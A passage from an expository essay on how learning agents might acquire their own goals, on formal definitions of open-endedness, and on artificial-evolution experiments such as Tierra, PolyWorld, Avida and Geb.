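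Developmental researchers, who model machine learning on how children learn, think even this leaves the agent too dependent on its designer. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) argues that agents trained on predefined tasks fall short of children, who invent problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. It defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it.

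Suppose the forager picks the north-east corner as its target but ends up at the water. It can store the attempt both as a failure to reach the corner and, in hindsight, as a success at reaching the water. It then scores both versions with its own progress function and updates its policy, so it learns something from every walk. Over time, it builds up a set of places it can reach.

A fully autotelic agent would learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which to practise next and how to recognise success. Colas and colleagues apply the word to any agent that chooses which goals to practise, even if its designers supply the rest. They give the example of Agent57, a DeepMind system that plays Atari games and chooses a balance between extrinsic and intrinsic reward before each episode. Its designers treated the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent. If we count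 the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic with no change to its code. So whether an agent chooses its own goals can depend on what we count as part of the agent.

Defenders of a designed reward can reply that a rich enough world makes an agent adopt many subgoals anyway, and that children's curiosity evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Colas and colleagues accept the point about evolution, so the remaining disagreement is over whether an agent's goals should serve a task during its own lifetime. A forager built on OaK would mostly practise routes that sometimes help it eat. An autotelic forager might practise reaching all 36 squares. Most of that practice is wasted if the food never moves, but if someone moves it to an unused corner, the autotelic forager already knows the way. In a larger world, no agent can practise everything, so it needs a good rule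 for choosing what to practise.

Two years later, *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) was more critical of agents that explore alone. These agents mostly set themselves concrete goals, such as making the camera image match one they have seen before, whereas people can want things nobody has seen, such as an efficient fusion reactor. The paper follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children take in conversations with others and turn them into tools for thinking. Language makes it easy to combine old goals into new ones, and it passes on what earlier generations found worth doing.

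Colas and colleagues therefore suggest using language models as imperfect models of human culture, from which agents could take ideas for goals. They also warn that culture can steer learners away from the truth, as belief in an Earth-centred universe misled astronomers, so they propose letting agents test and revise what they have absorbed. This substantially changes the original proposal, since many of the agent's goals would come from human text and the agent would only select and revise them.

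*Creating Complex Goals* proposes another way that goals could develop. An infant wants to be close to a caregiver and also wants to explore, but can't do both fully. It discovers that a smile from across the room partly replaces being held, and seeking smiles becomes a goal in its own right. Later, the child also comes to seek praise, good grades and social acceptance. The essay suggests that artificial agents could develop goals similarly, starting from a few simple, conflicting ones, but it reports no experiment with such an agent.

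### Bodies that can fail

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied it to artificial intelligence in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself from what it takes in, and dies if it stops. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whatever anyone else thinks, whereas a robot's low battery matters only because an engineer wrote a rule about it. Froese and Ziemke conclude that a system needs more than sensors and motors to have its own goals. It must also produce its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with the world in relation to the limits on its survival.

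By this standard, the forager has no goals. If it never eats, it gets a lower score but otherwise carries on exactly as before. The pole-balancing organisms that live or die without any reward come closer to having goals, but they do nothing to keep their own networks intact, because the computer does that for them.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm gets both its target and its surroundings from outside. He adds that computers separate software from hardware as far as possible, while in an organism the two are inseparable. Organisms also face a large world of poorly defined problems, while algorithms work in small worlds where every problem is already defined. On this account, artificial agents only mimic agency. In *Reward is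 enough*, by contrast, Silver and colleagues count even the agent's body as part of its environment.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's work on homeostatic reinforcement learning (2014) offers a way to put bodily needs into a reward. Let D be the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, which grows with hunger, thirst or cold. The reward at each step is the reduction in that distance, D now minus D at the next step. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward over a lifetime works out as

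total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the agent's future distance from the ideal, which keeps its body stable.

But somebody still has to decide how much each need counts. Suppose hunger and thirst each add one unit to D, and food and water lie in opposite corners, ten steps apart. A forager that stays beside the water is always hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so its average D is at most about 1.1. A forager that walks back and forth averages about 1.2, because thirst usually returns before it reaches the food and it has to turn back. The reward therefore favours never eating. Evolution would have removed such a weighting in a real animal, but in a simulation the designer or a process of selection has to correct it.

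An enactivist can also object that D is only a number, so nothing happens to the forager when D rises. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio responded to a similar concern by proposing robots made of soft materials that can tear, with sensors that register the damage. Such robots would meet the demand for vulnerability but not for self-production, because they would not build their own bodies.

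Functionalists reject the demand itself, because they hold that what makes something a goal, a belief or a pain is the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Enactivists may object that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A functionalist can reply that a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and that goals are more like calculations than storms. On this view, a simulated forager whose network decayed unless it used food for repairs would have the relevant kind of stake. No experiment could settle the dispute, because both sides could agree about everything the forager does and still disagree about whether it has goals.

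Jaeger's claim about ability matters more for a path to general AI than the claim about what goals really are. If algorithms can handle only well-defined problems, as Jaeger claims, they should fail on vague requests. Language models handle many vague requests well, which counts against a strict version of the claim. Jaeger could answer that people had already done much of the defining in the models' training text.

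### Instructions and human text

That answer is close to the view that guides most of the industry, which is that people already have plenty of goals and can simply tell a model what they want. OpenAI provided early evidence for this view in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of language models trained on examples of good responses and on people's preferences between responses. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The training didn't use a separate reward for each task, such as summarising a letter or planning a meal. GPT-3 already had much of the ability, and training on instructions made a model more likely to use its abilities as people intended.

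Training on text also helps an agent that will later learn by trial and error, because an agent that starts with random actions may never earn its first reward on a difficult task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gives models a reasonable starting point, since they get some answers right and can then improve from experience. Sutton disagreed. He thinks predicting text is not a goal in the relevant sense, because the prediction doesn't change the world, and without a goal nothing makes one action better than another.

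This objection is strongest against a model trained only to predict text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which does make some actions better than others. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Starting from human proofs did not prevent it from learning through experience. They still warn that agents can inherit mistakes from text, because an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They propose contact with the world as the remedy, and an agent can have that contact with or without pretraining first.

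The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton leave out one of the main ways people learn, which is from one another through language. Sutton's collaborator Javed partly agrees, saying in the Sequoia Capital interview that a system learning from experience should also meet human culture as part of that experience. In the same interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Javed and Sutton's main objection is that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it.

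Instructions have a different weakness in an agent world, because an agent left alone for a year will meet situations they don't cover. Someone who asks for a summary can say whether it is right, but nobody is there to correct this agent. A language model can write itself new instructions, but it will draw on human text to do so. That may be enough if the world resembles the one people write about. In a world with unfamiliar physics, or creatures whose needs differ from ours, human text could suggest goals that make little sense.

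### What has to be built in

Each position leaves something unlearned because a learner changes in response to experience, and some criterion has to determine which changes it keeps. If the learner learned that criterion, an earlier one must have guided that learning. A learner that began at some point cannot have an endless chain of earlier criteria, so it must have started with one it did not learn. That first criterion could be a goal that the learner represents, but it could also be a formula or the fact that some creatures leave copies and others do not.

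The forager can stand in for each proposal:

| Version of the forager | What it works out | What is built in |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating | The route, and drinking as a sub-goal | That eating is good |
| Given a reward found by search | The route, with a reward that no person picked | The fitness measure and the 3,240 candidates |
| Built on OaK | Its own subproblems | The reward, and the rule for ranking features |
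| Autotelic | Which targets to practise, and how to reach them | The rule for choosing, and usually the test for success |
| Homeostatic | What relieves each need | The ideal state, and the weight of each need |
| Evolved without reward | A tendency to seek food and water | What causes death, and what counts as a copy |
| Run by a language model | A plan for this grid | The training objective, the human text and any instructions |

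Enactivists have the best reply to this argument. A bacterium that falls apart stops existing without anyone having decided that it should, so nobody imposed its criterion. This is true of bacteria, but a simulated world has rules of decay and death only because a programmer wrote them, even if the programmer had no particular goal in mind.

Starting with built-in drives does not make an agent's later goals any less its own. People start with drives they did not choose, which evolution selected because they led to reproduction, yet some people take vows of celibacy. If built-in drives ruled out having goals of one's own, people would have none. An agent that is given goals can still develop others, because it may build new goals on the original ones and eventually act against the originals.

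The positions disagree about which level a designer should fix, and each choice has a drawback. Fixing a fitness measure instead of a reward, as in the forager experiment, can uncover a reward that nobody had thought of, but the search takes far more experience than learning from a ready-made reward. Fixing only the conditions for survival leaves even more to discover. Using human text reduces the search because people have already done much of it, but an agent that relies on it also starts with their idea of what is worth wanting.

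## What "open-ended" means in formal terms

Designers of agent worlds hope that the worlds will keep producing new abilities long after the design work ends. This capacity, called open-endedness, needs a precise definition because without one, nobody can tell whether a disappointing world is just slow or has nothing new left to produce, in which case running it longer wastes computing power. A poor definition doesn't help much either, since even Geb passed a statistical test based on one.

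*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus on a definition. *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) argues that trying to measure open-endedness misses the point, because an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and any measure based on that model will then fail to capture it. This is a serious difficulty, since someone who had begun tracking evolution half a billion years ago by measuring body shapes could not have detected language when it appeared. But people who fund an agent world still have to decide when to stop running it, and several groups have proposed tests.

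### New to an observer

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) starts by defining a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any time t, it will produce something at a later time t′ that the observer considers new. The observer can be a person or a program. Because there is always something new to come, the process must produce infinitely many different things.

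Sigaud and colleagues apply this definition to agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from an open-ended process. The forager's grid is not open-ended if each goal is a square to reach, because there are only 36 squares. It is open-ended if the goals are to drink ten times, then eleven times, and so on. Sigaud and colleagues give other trivial examples, such as counting to ever higher numbers or travelling at speeds ever closer to the agent's maximum. Such cases could be addressed by using a stricter observer or by requiring new kinds of goals, not just new goals, so that the forager might progress from reaching squares to storing food. They admit that new kinds of goals can be trivial too, and that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything.

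A strict test for this property would require watching the agent forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the total number of new goals over an agent's life and extrapolating. The agent fails if the curve levels off and passes if it keeps rising, even logarithmically. But a finite run may not show whether the curve will level off. Suppose Anna's agent finds an average of 100/n new goals on day n, and Ben's finds 100/n^1.1. After 1,000 days, Anna's has found about 750 goals and Ben's about 560, and both totals are still rising. Anna's total will grow without limit, but Ben's will never reach 1,060.

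A more practical test, which Sigaud and colleagues also discuss, is to leave an agent alone in a world for a long time and then give it tasks from that world that it did not know about in advance. This allows a fair comparison between agents that practised different things, but it measures what an agent has learned so far, not whether it would keep learning.

### Novel and learnable

Some researchers measure only newness. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by using an image model to compare each frame with all the earlier ones, then subtracting the highest similarity from one. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would probably score well. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires more than newness.

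In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be creatures, inventions or successive versions of an agent's policy. After seeing the first t artefacts, an observer uses a statistical model to predict artefact T, which lies further ahead. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and let E stand for its average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

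In other words, if the observer stopped learning at time t, something harder to predict would always lie further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable for an observer if seeing more of its history always makes a given artefact easier to predict. It is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows a research lab's papers. If the student knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations would be hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the later ones easier to predict.

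Television static fails the test, although it never repeats and can hold a curious agent's attention indefinitely. Suppose each pixel is black or white at random. The observer can learn how often each colour occurs, but will still guess half the pixels wrong, whether in the next frame or in one a year from now. Later frames are no harder to predict, so static is not novel. Repeatedly switching to channels with arbitrary, unrelated patterns of noise may surprise the observer each time, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

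Learnability can also be measured in practice. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), an observer's learning progress distinguished structured from unstructured images in a test based on handwritten digits. The observers were all computer models, so the result does not show that people would find the same images interesting.

The definition excludes static but admits some things that are no more promising. Consider a speck of dust that drifts along a line, moving each second by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². The best prediction of its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error is

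E[ℓ(t, T)] = (T − t)σ²

This error grows as T moves further ahead, so the speck is novel. It shrinks as the observer watches for longer, so the speck is also learnable. The speck therefore counts as open-ended, even though it only drifts. An agent world could count as open-ended in the same way if its creatures' colour changed at random from one generation to the next. The speck is learnable for the same reason as POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them. Hughes and colleagues count POET as learnable because each mutation is small and a course's ancestry is a good guide to its present features.

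Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer chooses the measure of error, so one who does not care about dust would choose a measure that ignores it. They do treat as interesting whatever the observer chooses to predict. But this leaves the hardest part, deciding what is interesting, to the observer. Researchers can also add requirements that a drifting speck would fail. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared world, requires that new artefacts also persist, build on earlier ones and become more complex.

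The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, kept finding strategies that surprised expert Go players, and the experts improved by studying them, so it was open-ended for them. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from such unusual play, and an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find anything novel in it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it makes novelty subjective. Hughes and colleagues answer that once the observer is fixed, experiments can measure whether a system is open-ended. That is true, but two laboratories using different observers could reach opposite verdicts on the same world and both be right.

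Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible tasks, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that period, and attribute the slowdown to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. The observer's memory matters too. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually start forgetting the earlier ones, and the sequence then stops being learnable for that reader. For example, an article on the chain rule is harder to follow for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is.

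### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

The main conclusion of the paper by Hughes and colleagues is that a superhuman AI must be able to invent things without any fixed end. They reason that people and societies build up knowledge this way, and that a superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

The argument is plausible if the range of tasks includes all of science, but the conclusion does not follow if the tasks form a finite list, even a long one. The Go oracle plays better than any human and never changes its strategy, so its successive policies contain nothing new. A collection of such oracles, one for each task, would be superhuman at everything on the list without being open-ended. The definition applies to what a system produces, whereas superhuman intelligence is an ability, which a system can have without continually using it.

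Learnability also creates a problem for the claim that every superhuman AI would be open-ended. An AI that proved correct theorems no human could ever understand would be superhuman at mathematics, but its work would eventually not be learnable for people, so it would not be open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues accept this and argue that a system people cannot follow would be neither safe nor very useful to them. That is a good reason to want a superhuman AI to be open-ended for humans, but it does not show that every superhuman AI would be. One could choose a more capable observer, perhaps another AI, but the claim would then be much less informative, because even a speck of dust is open-ended for some observers.

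Hughes and colleagues also argue that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended. Developers trained these models on fixed collections of data, so an observer who could model all of the data would eventually find nothing new in their output. No human can model that much data, so the argument supports only limited conclusions about human observers. They also concede that the argument may not apply to models that are retrained on new data or given new material to work with. They expected progress from larger models and more passively collected data to level off soon. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, so later progress does not show whether passive data alone would have been enough.

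The argument gives agent worlds less support than the title suggests. It concerns superhuman AI, and Hughes and colleagues say that an algorithm for generating general AI could aim for a system that passes a Turing test and produce nothing new afterwards. An open-ended system also need not be general, since AlphaGo plays only Go. Open-endedness doesn't guarantee thorough knowledge of one game either. Researchers found strategies that beat programs built on AlphaZero's design and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. The route Hughes and colleagues recommend starts with models that have already learned from human data, which would then help to choose new tasks, vary existing ideas and judge which results are interesting.

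### Learning that pays

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting any better, as a forager that wandered aimlessly would. They propose a definition based on reward. Roughly, an environment is open-ended if an agent can keep improving there and must keep acquiring useful information to do so.

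They work with bandits, simple learning problems named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. At each step, the agent chooses an action, called an arm, and receives a reward that may include random noise. The rewards depend on hidden facts, θ, that stay the same throughout. To measure useful information, Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ:

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

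I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the hidden facts θ and the action A. It measures how much someone could learn about θ by seeing which action the agent chose. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the forager faces eight boxes, and one of them, chosen at random, contains food worth one point. Picking a box blindly earns 1/8 of a point on average and requires no information. Earning half a point on average requires at least 0.41 nats. Finding the food every time requires ln 8 nats (about 2.08), or exactly three bits. With eight boxes, no reward level requires more than this, because three bits are enough to identify any one of them.

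This limit holds no matter how much else the agent could learn. If each box gave a reward that could be any real number between 0 and 1, opening one would reveal infinitely many digits, and so an infinite amount of information. But the agent would still only need to know which box was best.

Zhu and Van Roy score a run by averaging the bit-equivalent of the expected reward at each step over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. A bandit with any finite number of arms is not open-ended, because its average cannot exceed a fixed limit.

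Having infinitely many arms is not enough either. In the standard version, each arm's average reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, so trying one arm reveals nothing about the others. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T arms, and naming the best of them takes at most ln T nats, which is 6.9 nats after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The average can keep growing, but more and more slowly.

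Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. Imagine an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent turns on any finite set of them, and its reward is the sum of their hidden weights plus some noise. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so turning on an unknown switch loses a point on average. But about 16 per cent of the weights are positive. An agent that knows a weight can turn its switch on if the weight is positive and leave it off otherwise, which adds on average

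E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Knowing 100 weights therefore gives an expected reward of about 8.3. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward in this bandit requires at least two nats of information, so a reward of 8.3 requires at least 16.7 nats. The row never ends, so the agent can always raise its expected reward by learning more.

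If the rewards had no noise, an agent could try one new switch at each step and keep only the good ones on. Its expected reward at step t, counting from zero, would be 0.083t − 1. The average bit-equivalents, in nats, then compare as follows:

| Bandit | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eight arms | at most 2.08 | at most 2.08 |
| Infinitely many unrelated arms | at most 6.9 | at most 13.8 |
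| Insatiable, one new switch per step | at least 81 | at least 83,000 |

With noise, the agent needs a more careful method. In Thompson sampling, a common choice, the agent draws a random guess at the weights from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. On an endless row, any such guess makes infinitely many untried switches look good, so the agent would try to turn them all on. Considering only the first ten switches avoids this problem, but then the agent's bit-equivalent can never exceed ten times ln 2, or 6.9 nats. Zhu and Van Roy have the agent consider a limited number of switches and increase that number as it gains experience. They prove that this works, but somebody has to supply the schedule for the increases.

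Their definition measures how fast the need for information grows, which does not always match what people would mean by endless improvement. If the unrelated arms have average rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best of a thousand arms averages about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. The best available reward rises without limit, but too slowly for the environment to count as open-ended. By contrast, Zhu and Van Roy show that a version of the insatiable bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 still qualifies. Reaching an expected reward of 0.9999 in that version takes at least 17 nats of information, and reaching 0.999999 takes at least 26. An agent can keep acquiring information forever to make gains that few people would notice.

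### What a bandit leaves out

In a bandit, only the agent's knowledge changes from one step to the next. Zhu and Van Roy's theorems do not cover the forager's grid, where each step also affects what the forager can eat later. A bandit also has no other agents that learn, so the results cannot show whether an autocurriculum would run out. Zhu and Van Roy name environments with lasting state and changing conditions as an important next step.

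The insatiable bandit also never runs out because its designers gave it an infinite row of switches, all of the same kind. Someone who understands ten of them understands how the rest work, even without knowing their weights. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a classification by Banzhaf and colleagues in which variation is a new case that fits the existing model, innovation changes the model itself, and transformation changes the concepts used to build models. A system is open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation or transformation. Each new switch would count as variation, so the insatiable bandit would fail. An agent could keep learning useful facts about such a world forever without ever needing a new kind of ability.

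Finally, Zhu and Van Roy's reward is part of the environment from the start, so an agent can pass their test without ever choosing a goal. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish between goals that the environment supplies, goals that the agent generates itself, and goals that the agent generates under the influence of others, for example through demonstrations and instructions. A sequence of goals can be open-ended in all three cases, so finding that a world is open-ended would not show where its agents' goals come from.

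## Experiments with artificial evolution

The purest form of the proposal has no reward. It relies on a loop that runs in any population of creatures that copy themselves. Some of a creature's actions bring in resources, such as food or computing time. Once it has enough, it makes a copy of itself, with small random errors. Eventually it dies and leaves room for others. Creatures that gather more resources leave more copies, so their behavior spreads.

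A mutation that gives only a small reproductive advantage can spread through a population. Suppose one forager in 10,000 carries a mutation that lets it leave 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. Unless chance wipes out its line early on, the ratio of its descendants to the others grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, over a thousand generations, by which time they make up about two thirds of the population.

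Some researchers have set only the conditions for survival and waited to see what evolved. Others have also rewarded creatures for behaviour that the researchers chose. These rewards affect which creatures reproduce, so they bring back a goal designed by the researchers.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer whose creatures are short programs. Processor time serves as their energy and memory as their living space. Ray wrote a single 80-instruction ancestor by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there. When the memory is 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting creatures, mostly the oldest, though it deletes those that make errors sooner. There is no reward, and Ray gave the ancestor no ability beyond copying.

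Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. A Tierran program finds its own routines by searching nearby memory for short marker patterns. One flipped bit can turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but programs can run each other's code, so if a complete program is close enough in memory, the offspring finds and runs that program's copying routine.

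Some hosts evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions then evolved a way around it. Other hosts became what Ray calls hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and made it copy them instead. This drove the parasites extinct. Some hyper-parasites then evolved into creatures of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions evolved to exploit them.

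This is an autocurriculum with no designed goal, since each adaptation created an opening for another. The parasites also helped keep the population varied. When Ray turned off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host, only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million, including the parasite.

Over longer periods, change was much less steady. In runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs stayed close to the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. From then on, one or two sizes usually dominated, with chaotic interruptions. Nothing in Tierra rewarded any ability beyond copying, so every innovation Ray describes was a new way to copy or to exploit another program's copying.

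### Swimmers and cannibals

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of jointed blocks in a 3D world with simulated physics. Their bodies and the networks that controlled them evolved together. A program scored the animals on a task that Sims chose (swimming, walking, jumping or following a light), and those with the best scores reproduced. In a related experiment, pairs of animals competed for control of a cube.

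The bodies and movements were often ones nobody would have thought to design, but Sims chose the goals. More than a decade later, Channon wrote in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that several researchers had tried to replicate this work, but none had produced such impressive results. He also valued how easy the behaviour was to recognise, because anyone can see that a creature is swimming.

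Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, from the same period, came closer to the pure proposal. Its agents had small neural networks that could change during life, and they saw a simple image of their surroundings. They could eat, mate and fight, and they used energy as they moved. Yaeger used a score to keep early populations going, but once the agents reproduced often enough to sustain their population, only survival and mating mattered.

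In one early version of Yaeger's PolyWorld, parents lost no energy when they gave birth. A population evolved that stayed in one place, mated, and ate the offspring. This rule had much the same effect as a badly chosen goal, so a designer who removes the reward can still get the incentives wrong.

### Paying for stepping stones in Avida

Avida, another world of self-copying programs, let researchers test how much such incentives matter. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether populations would evolve a function called EQU. It compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement.

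The researchers gave organisms extra energy for performing any of nine logic functions. Each of the two easiest functions multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2, and EQU multiplied it by 32, with the others in between. An organism that performed all nine received 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions.

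| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that received energy only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more different programs on average (about 21.5 million) than populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). Without rewards for the simpler functions from which EQU could be built, selection did not preserve them. EQU still evolved at least once whichever one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was essential.

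The routes were also long and indirect. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor could have produced EQU, but the successful lines took between 51 and 721 mutational steps. In one population, a mutation destroyed the NAND function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation.

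These results support Stanley and Lehman's warning that a search rewarding only an ambitious result may never reach it. They also support Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of rewarding a series of increasingly hard tests, since the successful populations were rewarded in roughly that way. The researchers could build such a series because they knew how logic functions combine. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for general intelligence, and the experiment doesn't show that a simulated world would produce one by itself.

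### Do artificial worlds level off?

Counting how many populations evolve EQU only works for an ability chosen in advance. To compare worlds in which anything might evolve, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start by choosing a kind of component to track, such as a complete genome in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. Each component has a counter. Then:

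aᵢ(t) = the number of time steps for which component i has existed, if it still exists at time t

D(t) = the number of components that exist at time t

mean activity at time t = the sum of all aᵢ(t), divided by D(t)

If a world contains three components that have lasted 10, 4 and 1 steps, its diversity (D) is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. Another statistic, new activity, tracks components that have just lasted long enough to look useful. To judge how long that is, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" of the simulation, in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real run but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Components that outlast those in the shadow probably persist because they are useful.

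A system counts as unbounded if new activity continues and total activity grows at least in proportion to time. Logarithmic growth, which Sigaud and colleagues would accept, is not enough.

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Its diversity stopped growing whatever the settings. Diversity did grow in the two sets of fossil data they measured, one covering 7,111 families and the other 3,358 marine families. Part of that growth may be misleading, because researchers have fewer old fossils to study than recent ones. Bedau's group suspected that no artificial system of the time would pass the test.

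Channon's Geb did pass the test. Its world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with no food. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with it. Its neural network receives the outputs of nearby agents' networks. Survival therefore depends on the other agents. The first species to dominate each run turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Agents then evolved that turned to face members of this species and attack them. Channon could not work out what most later agents were doing.

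| | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, at extreme mutation rates | levels off | none | none |
| Echo, at its most active settings | levels off | continues | levels off |
| Fossil record | keeps growing | continues | levels off |
| Geb | levels off | continues | keeps growing |

Evolution counts as unbounded in both Geb and the fossil record, but for different reasons. On Earth, the number of taxonomic families kept growing. Geb had little room for variety because it allowed at most 400 agents with up to 20 neurons each, but its useful genes lasted longer and longer. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this combination only as a possibility they had never observed.

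Channon criticised the test himself. A single gene that never disappears can make mean activity grow without limit. In a world with 50 components, it adds 1/50 to the mean at every step. The shadow also drifts away from the real run and becomes a poor comparison. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every 1,000 steps and measured the median as well as the mean. Geb still passed in 15 of 20 runs. In the others, the population nearly died out or stopped reproducing, which Channon blames on its small size.

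Maley had already raised a more basic objection in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*. He built two toy models that, by his account, passed the original test, but they were so unimpressive that he concluded open-ended evolution must involve something more. Channon replied that one model produced less new activity than its shadow, that the other had lower mean activity than its shadow, and that Maley had examined both only during their early growth. This reply weakens Maley's examples but not his main point, because the statistics measure whether genes persist and new ones keep arriving, which doesn't show that agents are becoming more capable.

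In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon concluded that the most complex individuals can keep getting more complex as the world gets larger and each agent can have more neurons. It remains unclear what the added complexity is for. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) found unbounded total activity in another artificial-life program, but in their view no artificial system yet matches the biosphere.

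### Conditions for continued evolution

Measuring whether a world has levelled off does not explain how to prevent it. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that a world must meet:

- Individuals must satisfy some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial.
- New individuals must create new ways to satisfy that criterion.
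- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Chromaria is a simulated world built to test the idea. Its colourful creatures start at the centre and search for a place to plant themselves. Each gets one attempt, and it can reproduce only if its colours match the chosen spot well enough. At first, the only suitable places are along the colourful borders. But a planted creature becomes part of the landscape, so its colours can create a suitable place for others.

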